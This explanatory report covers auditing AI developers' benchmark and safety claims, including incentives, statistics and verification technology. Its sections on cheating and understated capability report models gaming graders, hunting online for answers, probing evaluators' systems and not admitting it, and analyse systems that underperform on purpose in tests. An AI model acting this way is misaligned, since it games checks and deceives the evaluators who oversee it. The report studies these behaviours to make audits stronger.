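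An evaluator that deals with the same developers repeatedly may keep its promise to audit in order to protect its reputation. Suppose each uncaught false claim costs the evaluator in the running example 10. If developers trust the promise, they don't lie, and the evaluator spends 13 per round on audits. If they don't trust it, audits and uncaught lies together cost the evaluator about 56 per round. Breaking the promise once saves 13, but losing developers' trust for even the next round costs 43 more. The evaluator should therefore keep its promise unless it cares less than a third as much about the next round as about this one.

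This calculation is encouraging, but it assumes developers can see whether the audits took place. The Danish experiment by Kleven and colleagues suggests that being audited raises people's estimate of the risk. But a developer may learn little from audits of its competitors if the evaluator keeps them confidential. A reputation for auditing also takes time to build. It may not survive a change of government, or matter much to an official who will leave before the next reports arrive.

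An evaluator can also hand the audits to someone else. *Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) showed that a government can do as well as if it were fully committed by giving a manager authority over tax audits and a simple pay scheme based only on publicly observable totals. The government does worse if it keeps the authority and commits to the same totals itself. For AI reports, the totals might be the number of high claims and the number of audits. The manager would have a reason to audit even when the evaluator didn't, provided the evaluator couldn't cut the manager's budget as soon as the reports looked honest.

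Delegation works only if the auditor stays independent of the developers. *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment* (Khalil and Lawarree, 2006) studies auditors who might collude with the party they check. If an auditor's independence is fairly easy to compromise, the auditor can be completely useless, and even very stiff sanctions for fraud don't make auditing worthwhile.

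*Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017) proposes having the agent report to a mediator, who randomly selects a contract. The principal sees the contract but not the report. Controlling what the principal learns can produce a better result than offering the agent a choice of contracts. A leaderboard owner could conceivably work this way, but a safety regulator could hardly agree not to read the safety reports.

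### Why bounties fail

One way to keep auditors motivated is to pay them for every false report they catch. This helps in the running example, where doubling H halves the share of weak developers that lie. But in *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) found that such bounties can fail completely when developers see the checker's effort before deciding how to behave.

One model is based on a proposal for regulatory markets, in which the government would set safety targets and require AI companies to hire private regulators to check that they meet them. Each regulator chooses whether to invest in good detection tools. In the main example, investing costs 1 and lets the regulator catch 60% of unsafe companies, while without investing it catches none. Companies observe this choice, and when the risks and the rewards for speed are in a middle range, they behave safely only if their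 regulator has invested.

When regulators are paid a bounty for catching unsafe companies, a regulator that invests catches nobody, because its companies behave safely to avoid being caught. It loses 1, while a regulator that doesn't invest loses nothing. In simulations with 50 regulators and 50 companies that copy their more successful peers, the regulators stop investing and the companies remain unsafe. A larger bounty wouldn't help, because the regulator never collects it. Unlike the tax agency, this regulator acts first and could commit itself to effective checks, but the bounty doesn't reward it for preventing violations.

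Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator and withdrawing the payment if it misses unsafe behaviour it should have detected. With a payment of 1.2, a regulator that invests and keeps its companies safe earns 0.2, and one that doesn't invest loses the payment and earns nothing. In the simulations, many regulators then invest, though some become complacent when all the companies behave well. The scheme can also be slow to start, because if companies stay unsafe whatever the regulator does, a regulator that invests keeps its payment only 36% of the time and makes a loss.

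An AI evaluator could pay hired auditors in the same way, with a fee that they forfeit if a report they approved turns out to be false. Someone else would then have to find the false reports that the auditors approved. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would still need a strong monitoring capacity of its own, so their scheme reduces the work of checking developers but adds the work of checking the auditors.

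### Fixed rules or an inspector's judgment

A binding rule may stop an experienced inspector from following up a suspicion. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) compares discretion with binding commitment in the oversight of American accounting firms. These firms used to review one another's work, but after a 2002 law, a public board took over inspections of the audits of listed companies. In the paper's model, peer reviewers are experts who receive a private signal about whether an audit has failed and then decide how closely to inspect it. The board receives no such signal and commits to a level of checking before the auditor decides how much effort to make. These are deliberate simplifications, since real reviewers and inspectors both have some private information and some ability to commit.

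An inspector that relies on judgment does better than a committed one only if its signal is informative enough. With a good signal, the inspector can check the audits that have probably failed, and auditors work harder because they know this. With an uninformative signal, the committed inspector does better because its promise to check makes auditors more careful.

The signal may not have to be very good for discretion to do better than a commitment to audit. In one case, a check that is certain to find a failure costs as much as the loss it prevents, and the penalty is 1.6 times the cost of flawless work. Solving the equations of Gao and colleagues for this case shows that discretion does better once the reviewer privately learns the truth in about 6% of cases. If such a check costs two and a half times the loss, the figure rises to about 8%. In this model some audits always fail, so a reviewer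 with discretion always has some reason to check. The case for commitment could be stronger where the threat of an audit would otherwise make everyone honest.

Higher checking costs and stronger penalties both favour the committed inspector. When penalties rise, an inspector with discretion expects more careful work and so checks less, as the evaluator in the running example does when F rises. The committed inspector checks more, because each promised check now has a larger effect on behaviour.

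Whether to audit AI reports at a fixed rate or only when one looks suspicious may depend on the kind of test. An evaluator that can easily re-run part of a public benchmark, or compare a model with its predecessors, often has useful evidence before it starts a full audit. It usually has much less evidence when a developer reports an internal safety test, so auditing those reports at a fixed rate makes more sense.

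## What does it take for an audit to catch an inflated score?

Most theory so far assumes that auditing a false report exposes it, but a real audit can miss one. The auditor has to test the right model with the right harness, ask enough questions to tell an exaggeration from bad luck, and make sure that the model solved the tasks instead of looking up the answers. If a developer claims 88% for a model whose true accuracy is 85%, an auditor needs about 775 independent questions for an 80% chance of catching the exaggeration, but the benchmark GPQA Diamond has only 198.

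### Getting the right model and harness

The auditor first has to establish which model it is testing. An ordinary customer account shows only a model's name, and the developer decides which model runs under that name. OpenAI used the name o3 for two systems that performed very differently. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers have an incentive to give customers a different model from the one they advertised, because good models can cost more to run. During an audit, a dishonest developer would instead send the auditor's questions to a stronger model. To rule this out, the auditor needs a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that the model acquires in training. A hash is a short code that changes if the weights change at all, so it can show whether the audited model is the one the developer tested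 and sold.

Safety filters can make an accurate score look inflated. The public version of Astra refuses to write working exploits, so an auditor with a customer account would measure a much lower cyber score than OpenAI published. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a trusted tester, so it can switch off the filters and measure what the model can do.

The auditor then needs the developer's harness, including the program that marks the answers. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an agentic benchmark on which swapping one competitive harness for another moved the same model's pass rate by 4.9 to 7.2 points. An auditor that guessed at the harness could mistake such a gap for a lie, or miss a lie because its own harness worked better than the developer's.

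Even experienced evaluators can get the settings wrong. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the agency was running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. CAISI found no clear rule in the benchmark's documentation and learned of the difference only by reading records that other evaluators had posted.

### Choosing the tasks and running them

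An auditor can check whether the model actually gets the published score by re-running the developer's own questions. To rule out contamination, where the model has already seen the questions in training, the auditor needs new questions of the same kind.

An auditor also needs to check the program that marks the answers. To create SWE-bench Verified, 93 software developers screened 1,699 programming tasks, and 68.3% of the tasks failed the screening. A year later, 26 of the 500 tasks in the cleaned-up test still had checks that accepted wrong solutions, according to Zhang and colleagues. They also mention an exploit that scored 100% on this test and two others without solving any tasks, because the agent could alter the software environment in which the official program marked its work. An auditor that uses the official program will reproduce these errors along with the score.

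Other faults push the auditor's score down. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did during a test, and found refusals and tools that didn't work properly. A model that refuses a task or can't open a file gets no credit, even if it could have solved the problem. The auditor therefore has to read its own transcripts before concluding that a low score contradicts the developer's.

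### Agents that find the answers instead of solving the task

A model can also earn points that it doesn't deserve. In November 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the results of a search for cheating in the agency's old test logs. Hamin and Edelman, who work at CAISI, a part of NIST, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the test implements it. A model can cheat in this sense without intending to and without breaking a stated rule.

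| Test | How agents cheated | Share of logs with a successful cheat (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers and walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code that contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that worked only for the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's private version (known software flaws) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

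In one Cybench run, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for text in the format of the secret answer and submitted what it found. On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to send a request designed to trap a server in an endless loop. Instead, it overwhelmed the server with an endless stream of random data, and the marking program counted this as a success.

These rates are small, but they are averages over several models, so the effect on a single model can be larger. CAISI found that all the cases in the table's third row came from one model, o4-mini, which passed five of the 498 tasks this way. This raised its score by about one percentage point. CAISI had people confirm each case, but it warns that its search may have missed others.

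Attempts to cheat are much more common than successes. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat on its cyber tests at least some of the time. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. On one task, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems.

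Asking the model whether it cheated doesn't work well. The models AISI tested described their attempts to cheat as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention them in their written reasoning. An auditor therefore needs the complete transcript of commands and results. Transcripts are slow to read, and CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three AI models read each one, along with the intended solution and a list of known tricks. Each model rates its confidence that the agent cheated from 1 to 10, and CAISI counts cases with an average of at least 5. CAISI staff check the results because the models sometimes miss cheating and sometimes report it where there was none. Cheating can undermine a whole evaluation, and AISI says it significantly affected the assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that independently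 tests AI models.

An auditor can also test for cheating by including a few impossible tasks. CAISI's *Background* mentions that researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, on which any success has to come from cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases. The results on such tasks would give the auditor a rough idea of how far to trust the rest of the score.

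To find out whether cheating inflated the published score, the auditor needs the developer's transcripts as well as its own. If the developer let agents use the internet and the auditor doesn't, their scores may differ even though both reported their results accurately. Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, found that blocking a website that hosts many benchmarks cut performance by about 15%. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline and allows only approved websites on its cyber tests. A developer that didn't take such precautions has overstated its model's ability, perhaps without knowing it.

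### How many questions it takes to expose three points

Once the auditor trusts its own score, it has to decide whether the score is low enough to reject the claim. Suppose a developer claims 88% and the auditor asks n independent questions. It should fix a cut-off in advance, low enough that an honest developer would fall below it only 5% of the time. On the usual bell-curve approximation, this cut-off is 1.645 standard errors below the claim:

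0.88 − 1.645 × √(0.88 × 0.12 / n).

If the true accuracy is 85%, the auditor will catch the exaggeration 80% of the time when the cut-off is 0.842 standard errors above 85%:

0.85 + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / n).

Setting the two expressions equal gives

0.03 = (1.645 × 0.325 + 0.842 × 0.357) / √n.

The square root of n is therefore 0.835 / 0.03, or 27.8, so n is about 775. The required n grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration, so halving the exaggeration roughly quadruples n.

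| True accuracy, if the claim is 88% | Questions needed for an 80% chance of detection | Chance of detection with 198 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 86.5% | 3,004 | 17% |
| 85% | 775 | 38% |
| 82% | 204 | 79% |
| 78% | 78 | 98% |

An auditor using a test the size of GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, would usually miss a three-point exaggeration and usually catch a six-point one. Combining several claims would help. If a developer exaggerated by three points on each of four tests of this size, the auditor would have 792 questions in all, enough to expose the pattern even if none of the four gaps was convincing alone. This calculation requires the questions to be independent, and an auditor learns less from ten questions about the same passage than from ten about different passages.

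### What repeated runs add

Rerunning the same 198 questions can test a developer's claimed average on those questions very precisely, though it is no substitute for having 775 questions. Suppose a model always gets 80% of the questions right, always gets 10% wrong and gets the remaining 10% right half the time. Its average score is 85%. Only the last group varies from run to run, so the standard deviation of a single run is √(0.10 × 0.25 / 198), or 1.1 points. Averaging 16 runs reduces this to 0.28 points. If the developer claims an average of 88% on these questions, the three-point gap is more than ten times the standard deviation of the auditor's average, and the auditor can be confident that the claim is wrong.

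The 16 runs are much less informative about how the model would do on other questions of the same kind. The 198 questions might happen to suit the model, and repeating them can't correct for that. The standard error for the model's general ability falls only from 2.5 points with one run to 2.3 with 16, and more runs would not reduce it much further.

The auditor therefore needs to know what it is checking. A published GPQA Diamond score is a claim about 198 particular questions, so running those questions repeatedly is a powerful test of it. The standard errors in Epoch's comparison of eight models were about as large as if Epoch had drawn new questions each time, so it could probably have detected smaller gaps than those errors implied. But if the auditor suspects contamination, it has to use new questions, and then it needs hundreds more.

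The developer's own score is noisy too. If the developer ran the test ten times and published the best result, the score would rise by 1.7 points on average in this example, which an auditor with 16 runs could detect. But an honest developer that ran the test once may also have been lucky. If the auditor treated the published score as exact and rejected any score significantly above its own 16-run average, about a third of honest one-run reports would fail. Developers should report how many runs they averaged so that the auditor can allow for this.

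### Do better models cost more to verify?

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, argues that they do. The paper, a preprint by an independent researcher, concerns calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. Wang asks how precisely an auditor can measure the average mismatch from m questions with known answers. Apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, the error of the best possible method in the worst case is

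(Lε / m)^(1/3),

where ε is the share of questions the model gets wrong and L limits how quickly the mismatch can change as confidence changes. The result assumes that there is such a limit, that the auditor doesn't choose questions according to the model's confidence, and that most of the model's confidence levels are close to its actual accuracy.

By itself, the formula implies that better models are easier to check, because the measurement error shrinks as ε falls. If L is 1 and we ignore the constant, measuring the mismatch to within five points takes 800 questions for a model that is wrong 10% of the time and 400 for one that is wrong 5% of the time. Wang gets the opposite result by requiring the precision to improve along with the model. To measure the mismatch to within half the model's error rate, an auditor needs 3,200 questions for the better model instead of 400.

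That requirement is sometimes reasonable, because a five-point margin is useless for a model that gets one answer in a hundred wrong. Wang also shows that no method can detect a mismatch of this size with far fewer than 1/ε questions. Intuitively, a sample of 20 questions will usually contain no mistakes by such a model.

Most capability reports state accuracy, which is easier to verify than calibration. On MMLU, an exam-style benchmark with 14,042 questions, Wang puts the smallest verifiable difference at 0.6 points for accuracy and 2.8 for calibration. For accuracy, too, a lie of a given size gets easier to catch as models improve. Exposing a claim of 98% when the truth is 95% takes about 190 questions, compared with about 775 for a claim of 88% when the truth is 85%. The number of questions needed rises again only because the differences that matter get smaller near the top of a leaderboard,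 where telling 99% from 98% takes about 790.

Audits can therefore work even when errors are rare. By the same calculation, if Astra's true hallucination rate was 4.2%, about 330 questions would give an auditor an 80% chance of rejecting the 2% rate that OpenAI briefly published.

Wang also claims that without an answer key, no grader can reliably measure a model's calibration in the worst case, because the model's outputs look the same whether or not its confidence is justified. This matters to auditors who hope to save money by having one AI model grade another. The proof holds when the grader has no information about the right answers. Wang extends it to graders of any capability, which goes too far in practice, since a grader that can solve physics problems can supply a good part of a physics answer key itself. Still, the result suggests that auditors should be wary of a grader with no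 more knowledge than the model under test.

### How missed lies change the audit rate

The detection rate, d, is the chance that an audit of a false report finds it false. If the evaluator audits with probability p, a liar is caught with probability p × d and otherwise keeps its gain. The average profit from lying is therefore

(1 − pd) × G − pd × F,

and lying stops paying when pd reaches G/(G + F). In the running example, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 3, that threshold is 25%. An evaluator whose audits catch every lie has to audit a quarter of high claims, while one whose audits catch half of them has to audit half. If d is below 25%, lying pays even when the evaluator audits everybody.

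The same formula applies to GPQA Diamond. An auditor that asks 198 new questions catches a three-point exaggeration 38% of the time, so it has to audit 66% of high claims to deter one. It catches a 1.5-point exaggeration only 17% of the time, so even auditing every high claim would not be enough. But a smaller exaggeration is probably worth less to the developer. If the developer gains only 0.5 from it, the threshold falls to 14%, and auditing 83% of high claims would deter it.

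An evaluator can choose between many quick audits and fewer thorough ones. Deterring a three-point exaggeration across 50 high claims takes about 33 audits of 198 questions each or 16 audits of 775 each. The thorough audits take less work overall if setting one up takes more work than running about 300 questions. That is probably true for agentic tests, where the auditor has to rebuild a complicated harness, but perhaps not for a simple multiple-choice test.

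A larger penalty can also make up for weak detection. If F rises from 3 to 9, the threshold falls to 10%, and audits that catch only 17% of lies are enough if the evaluator audits 58% of high claims. However, honest developers sometimes fail audits, and they would face the larger penalty too.

### When honest developers fail

At the cut-off for a claim of 88%, an honest developer fails an audit 5% of the time. In the running example, a developer with a strong model that fails by mistake loses the $10 million it had earned and another $30 million, for a total of $40 million. If the evaluator uses 775 questions and audits 31% of high claims, each honest developer loses $625,000 on average. With 50 honest claims per round of reporting, there are about four false alarms in every five rounds.

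If the threat of audits deters all developers from lying, every developer that fails an audit is innocent. An evaluator that imposed the full penalty after one bad score would then punish only honest developers.

A stricter standard of proof reduces this harm but catches fewer dishonest developers. If the evaluator lowers the cut-off so that only 1% of honest developers fail, the detection rate falls from 80% to 59%. The evaluator then has to carry out 21 audits instead of 16, but false alarms fall from 0.8 to 0.2 per round.

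It is better to repeat a failed audit with 775 new questions and penalise the developer only if it fails again. An honest developer then fails both audits 0.25% of the time, while a liar fails both 64% of the time. The evaluator has to start audits of 39% of high claims, but few honest developers need a second audit, so the total is still about 21 audits per round. False alarms fall to one every 20 rounds.

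Testing twice protects developers from bad luck but not from an auditor's mistake. If the auditor uses the wrong software interface for a model like Minimax's, the model will do badly both times. The auditor should show the developer its settings and transcripts before reaching a verdict, even though a dishonest developer will use them to invent excuses. If the auditor checked half of all claims and failed half of the honest ones it checked, a developer with a strong model would do no better on average than one that reported a mediocre score.

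### Tasks the developer hasn't seen

A developer can raise a score without lying if it trains its model for the test. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study a version of this that goes beyond leaked questions. Suppose an evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, such as algebra and contract law, that covers only part of what society needs from a model. A developer that wants a high score will put its effort into those tasks. Truong and colleagues prove that a published fixed list can't guarantee the best model for society if the list might omit something useful.

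Random selection can restore the incentive to train broadly. In their model, the evaluator draws one task at random from those it knows, after the developer has finished the AI system. The developer doesn't know which tasks the evaluator has, so it prepares for everything it thinks might come up, which could include tasks the evaluator has never thought of. An evaluator that can't test chemistry may still get a system that is good at chemistry, if the developer thinks chemistry might be on the test. The closer the developer's guesses are to what society needs, the better the resulting system.

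This advantage fades with repetition, because every round reveals some of the evaluator's tasks and the developer gradually learns what it can safely neglect. Using more tasks per round makes scores steadier but reveals the tasks faster. With 400 possible tasks, the paper's upper limit on the harm reaches half its maximum after 50 rounds of eight tasks, or after 13 rounds of 32. The larger rounds halve the random variation in the score.

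An evaluator can recover by finding out what its tests leave out, for example from users' complaints, and adding tasks to fill the gaps. Truong and colleagues simulated this with eight skills estimated from 48 AI systems' answers to a benchmark. Their evaluator could initially test only four of the skills. Without corrections, the harm kept growing over 200 rounds, but with regular corrections it peaked and then fell. The developers were simulated, so the experiment tests the model's logic more than its realism. The paper also notes that evaluators can be slow to add tasks even when new ones are available. HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, although researchers were producing hundreds a year.

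None of this directly addresses false reports, because the evaluator in the model measures the score itself and the developer has no chance to lie about it. But undisclosed tasks are useful in an audit too, because a developer can't have trained on questions it has never seen. If its AI model scores 88% on the public questions and 80% on undisclosed ones, either the public score is inflated or the undisclosed questions are harder. The auditor can tell which by giving both sets to several other AI models. If they also score eight points lower on the undisclosed questions, those questions are probably harder.

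Outsiders can't check an auditor's work if the questions are secret. One solution is for the auditor to publish each set of questions after using it and write a new set for the next round. This is expensive, but it also prevents developers from learning what will be on the next test.

### Proving a score without handing over the model

Developers don't want to share their model weights with outside auditors, who in turn want to keep their test questions from developers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists verifiable audits and outside access to models among the field's unsolved problems. Secure hardware and cryptography each offer a way to prove which model produced a score while keeping the model private.

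In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip first signs a statement of what software is running inside. The developer and the auditor check this statement, then send in the model and the test, both encrypted. The software runs the test and releases only the final score, with a signed certificate that ties it to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. The certificate goes into a public log. Customers can later check that the model answering them has the same hash, provided it also runs in secure hardware. The system also prevents some honest errors, such as mixing up the results of two versions.

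The prototype worked, but only with a small model and at a high cost. Schnabl and colleagues ran Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which they had to compress to fit into the available memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip. The certificate is accurate for the compressed model, but an auditor who compared it with the full model's score would find a 7.5-point gap even though nobody had lied.

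Producing 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models write) cost $5.80 in the prototype, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the graphics chip. The prototype was also about 110 times slower. If a model wrote 5,000 tokens for each of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, one run would take about six days instead of 82 minutes. Most of the extra cost came from using general-purpose processors. Schnabl and colleagues expect secure graphics chips to reduce the cost ratio to about five, but they hadn't built such a version. They also note that secure mode didn't work across several of these chips at once, and the largest models need many.

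Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the secure hardware, in this case Amazon. Researchers have found ways to attack such systems, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced government. The chips may still be good enough for an audit of a company that would face prosecution for tampering.

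A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince others that it carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing the private numbers in it or requiring them to trust a chip maker. In South and colleagues' system, the developer translates its model into mathematical constraints and commits to a hash of the weights. For each test question, it publishes a proof that the model with this hash gave the stated answer. Anyone can check the proofs quickly. The developer can also combine them into a single proof of the overall score, which keeps the individual answers private.

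Generating the proofs takes the most computation. The developer needs a separate proof for every token a language model writes, which would mean nearly a million for the GPQA Diamond run above. The developer can produce them in parallel and after the test, but Schnabl and colleagues describe this approach as orders of magnitude slower than secure hardware. South and colleagues demonstrated it on small models, including a language model designed to replicate GPT-2. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes rapid progress since 2017, but proofs for a full evaluation of a frontier model still look a long way off.

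Both methods would expose a developer that invented a score or reported one model's result under another's name, but neither shows that the score is a fair measure of the model. A developer could certify ten runs and publish the best one, unless the public log recorded every run automatically. The hash of a model doesn't reveal whether the test questions were in its training data. If an agent crashes a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw and the marking program accepts this, the certificate will confirm the undeserved point. A developer that wants a low score can use a poor prompt, stop after one attempt and still obtain a valid certificate.

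## Can an audit show that a developer understated a capability?

An audit can show that a developer understated a capability if the auditor gets the model to do something the developer reported it couldn't do. If the auditor also fails, that doesn't prove the developer's claim, because the model may lack the ability or both the developer and the auditor may have tested it badly.

Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, borrow a comparison with pianists. A good pianist can play badly on purpose, but a bad one can't play well, so only a good performance settles whether a pianist is good. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, similarly argue that tests give a lower bound on a model's capability but never an upper bound. In their example, which is now old, GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded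 only 5% of the time on a test of exploiting a common type of software flaw. With a better scaffold, the same model succeeded 71% of the time on its first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

Even a success needs checking, since the model may have looked up the answer or been lucky. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study led by AISI, counts a model as capable of a task only if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts.

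### Auditing the low reports

The incentive to misreport in the running example reverses when less capable models face lighter duties. Suppose a regulator requires expensive safeguards for models that are good at hacking. A developer with such a model can avoid them by reporting that it is weak at hacking. With the same gain of 1 and loss of 3, the deterrence threshold is still 25%, but it now applies to reports of low capability.

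The detection rate for an understated capability depends on how well the auditor can elicit that capability. Asking more questions helps an auditor detect an inflated score, but it doesn't help detect an understated capability if the auditor's prompts and tools are too poor to show what the model can do. The table gives the audit rate at which a developer no longer gains by lying. The last column assumes that 20% of the models reported as weak really have the capability.

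| Chance that an audit draws out a hidden capability | Lowest audit rate that deters | Audits per 20 low reports | Chance that the model has the capability after a failed attempt to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 5.6 | 2% |
| 60% | 42% | 8.3 | 9% |
| 40% | 63% | 12.5 | 13% |
| 25% | 100% | 20 | 16% |
| 10% | None | – | 18% |

An auditor's failure to elicit a higher capability is therefore evidence that the capability is low, but the strength of that evidence depends on the auditor's skill. A skilled auditor's failure lowers the regulator's suspicion that the developer understated the capability from 20% to 2%, while a poor auditor's failure barely changes it.

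Auditors don't know their own detection rates, because they never hear about most of the capabilities they miss. They could estimate these rates by practising on models with deliberately hidden abilities. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) often recovered these abilities without the password, even from a small number of good demonstrations. Without demonstrations, rewarding the model for good answers often worked, but less reliably. A regulator could mix locked models with ordinary ones and count how many its auditors catch. The estimate would be rough, since an ability that nobody has managed to elicit may be harder to find than one hidden behind a password.

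### Exemptions that reward failure

Townsend's borrower could claim any return, and only a check could contradict him. In models of partial verification, some lies are impossible. For example, someone who never graduated can't show a diploma, though a graduate can hide one. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied agents whose possible claims depend on the truth in this way. They worked out when a designer can consider only schemes that make everyone report honestly, without losing any outcome that another scheme could achieve.

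Their condition is that if A can pass as B, and B can pass as C, then A can pass as C. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) applies it to evidence that people can hide but not fabricate. Test scores also satisfy it, because a model that can score 80% can imitate one that can score only 60%, and either can imitate one that can score only 40%.

Ball and Kattwinkel give an example that shows the difficulty for safety rules. The only test available is one that strong candidates can pass and weak ones can't, but that anyone can fail on purpose. A designer can reserve a prize for strong candidates by giving it to those who pass, but can't reserve it for weak candidates, because strong ones would fail deliberately to get it. An exemption from safety duties is a prize for weak models, so a regulator can't restrict it to them by using a test whose result the developer controls,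 however hard or accurate the test is.

A benefit can be reserved for less capable models if developers have no control over their models' scores. This is a good argument for outside audits, since auditors who use their own prompts and tools remove most of that control. But the developer still built the model and may have prepared it for inspection. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it, and how HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but began rejecting them months later. A developer could similarly lock a dangerous ability behind a password before an audit.

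### When an AI system has a reason to pass

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) develops a theory of agents that can conceal their capabilities but not counterfeit them. The agent is the AI system itself, not the company that built it. The system has a bias, meaning that its goals differ from its user's. The user commits in advance to a rule that sets how much freedom the system gets based on its performance in an evaluation.

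Suppose the system buys supplies, and the right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The system knows the right amount but overspends by a fixed sum, its bias, unless it reaches a limit set by the user. If the user's loss is the square of the error, the best limit is $100 minus the bias. For example, a system that overspends by $10 reaches a $90 limit whenever the right amount is between $80 and $100, and the average of those amounts is $90.

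Now suppose that a weak system can handle purchases of up to $80 and overspends by $30, while a strong one can handle any purchase and overspends by $10. The best limits are $70 for the weak system and $90 for the strong one. The strong system has no reason to fail the evaluation, because failing would lower its limit, and the weak system can't pass. The user therefore does as well as if they could see each system's capability and bias directly.

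The evaluation stops working if the weak system overspends by $10 and the strong one by $40. The user wants to let the weak system spend the full $80 it can handle and limit the strong one to $60, but the strong system would then fail the evaluation on purpose to get the higher limit. If both kinds are equally common, the user's best choice is a single limit of about $71, which doesn't require an evaluation.

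Bergemann and colleagues prove general versions of both results. Evaluation achieves the full-information outcome when more capable systems are less biased, and it is useless when they are more biased. If moderately capable systems are the most biased, evaluation can still help somewhat, because the user can give the most capable systems more freedom. The results cover only rules that set an upper limit, and they assume that all systems with the same capability have the same bias. The general principle is that a system will show its full capability only if doing so never reduces its freedom.

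### From the AI system to its developer

Developers have an incentive to understate their models' dangerous capabilities because their safety duties grow with those capabilities. The duties create this incentive even for a developer that is as trustworthy as its competitors.

The assumption that nobody can fake a capability holds for developers only when someone else observes the test. A developer that tests its model in private can invent a high score as easily as a low one. Invented high scores are a concern in launch posts, but not much of one in safety filings.

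The pessimistic result is less relevant to developers because the user in the model can't fine the system and never investigates a failed evaluation, whereas a regulator can fine a developer and investigate a low score. In the running example, the regulator can treat weak and strong models differently and still get honest reports if the chance of an audit multiplied by the detection rate exceeds 25%. The result is best read as a warning about the limits of developers' own tests without audits. Developers also lose customers if a low score becomes public, while an AI system that fails loses at most some freedom. The risk of losing customers discourages developers from understating capabilities in public reports, but not in confidential filings.

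A regulator could also give developers a reason to pass some tests, for example by allowing a wider release of models that reliably detect attempts to misuse them. The regulator then wouldn't have to search for a hidden ability to detect misuse, because the developer would want a high score.

### Higher stakes, lower scores

The incentive to hold back grows with the consequences of the score. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, calculates by how much, again for an AI system that knows its own capability. The system chooses how well to perform on a test, and holding back costs it half the square of the shortfall. With probability ω, the score affects a later decision on whether to deploy the system. Each additional point then reduces the chance of deployment by ν. If deployment is worth B to the system and it weights the future by δ, holding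 back a little more is worthwhile until the shortfall reaches

δ × B × ω × ν.

Suppose a system has a capability of 0.8, values deployment at 1, and weights the future and the present equally. Suppose also that when the score affects deployment, each unit of score lowers the system's chance of being deployed by 0.4. The system scores 0.8 if the score never affects deployment, 0.6 if it does half the time, and 0.4 if it always does. The test is equally accurate in all three cases, but the system scores lower the more the evaluator relies on the test.

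Every system in this model holds back by the same amount unless its score reaches zero, so an evaluator who knew the stakes could add the shortfall back to the score. Real evaluators won't know the stakes precisely enough to do this. For a developer, the cost of holding back is mainly the sales it loses through a poor result. That cost is small if the test is confidential, and halving it would double the shortfall. A regulator can't ignore dangerous capabilities to discourage developers from holding back, but it can rely less on each score by also using evidence that the developer doesn't control.

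### How much stronger testing raises a score

In recent experiments, better elicitation produced large gains on some tests and almost none on others. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than usual, let them submit many answers, and used software that summarised their earlier work when it became too long. Each model made ten attempts at every task, and in half of those attempts it was told whether each answer was right.

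| Test | Usual limit (tokens per attempt) | Higher limit | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

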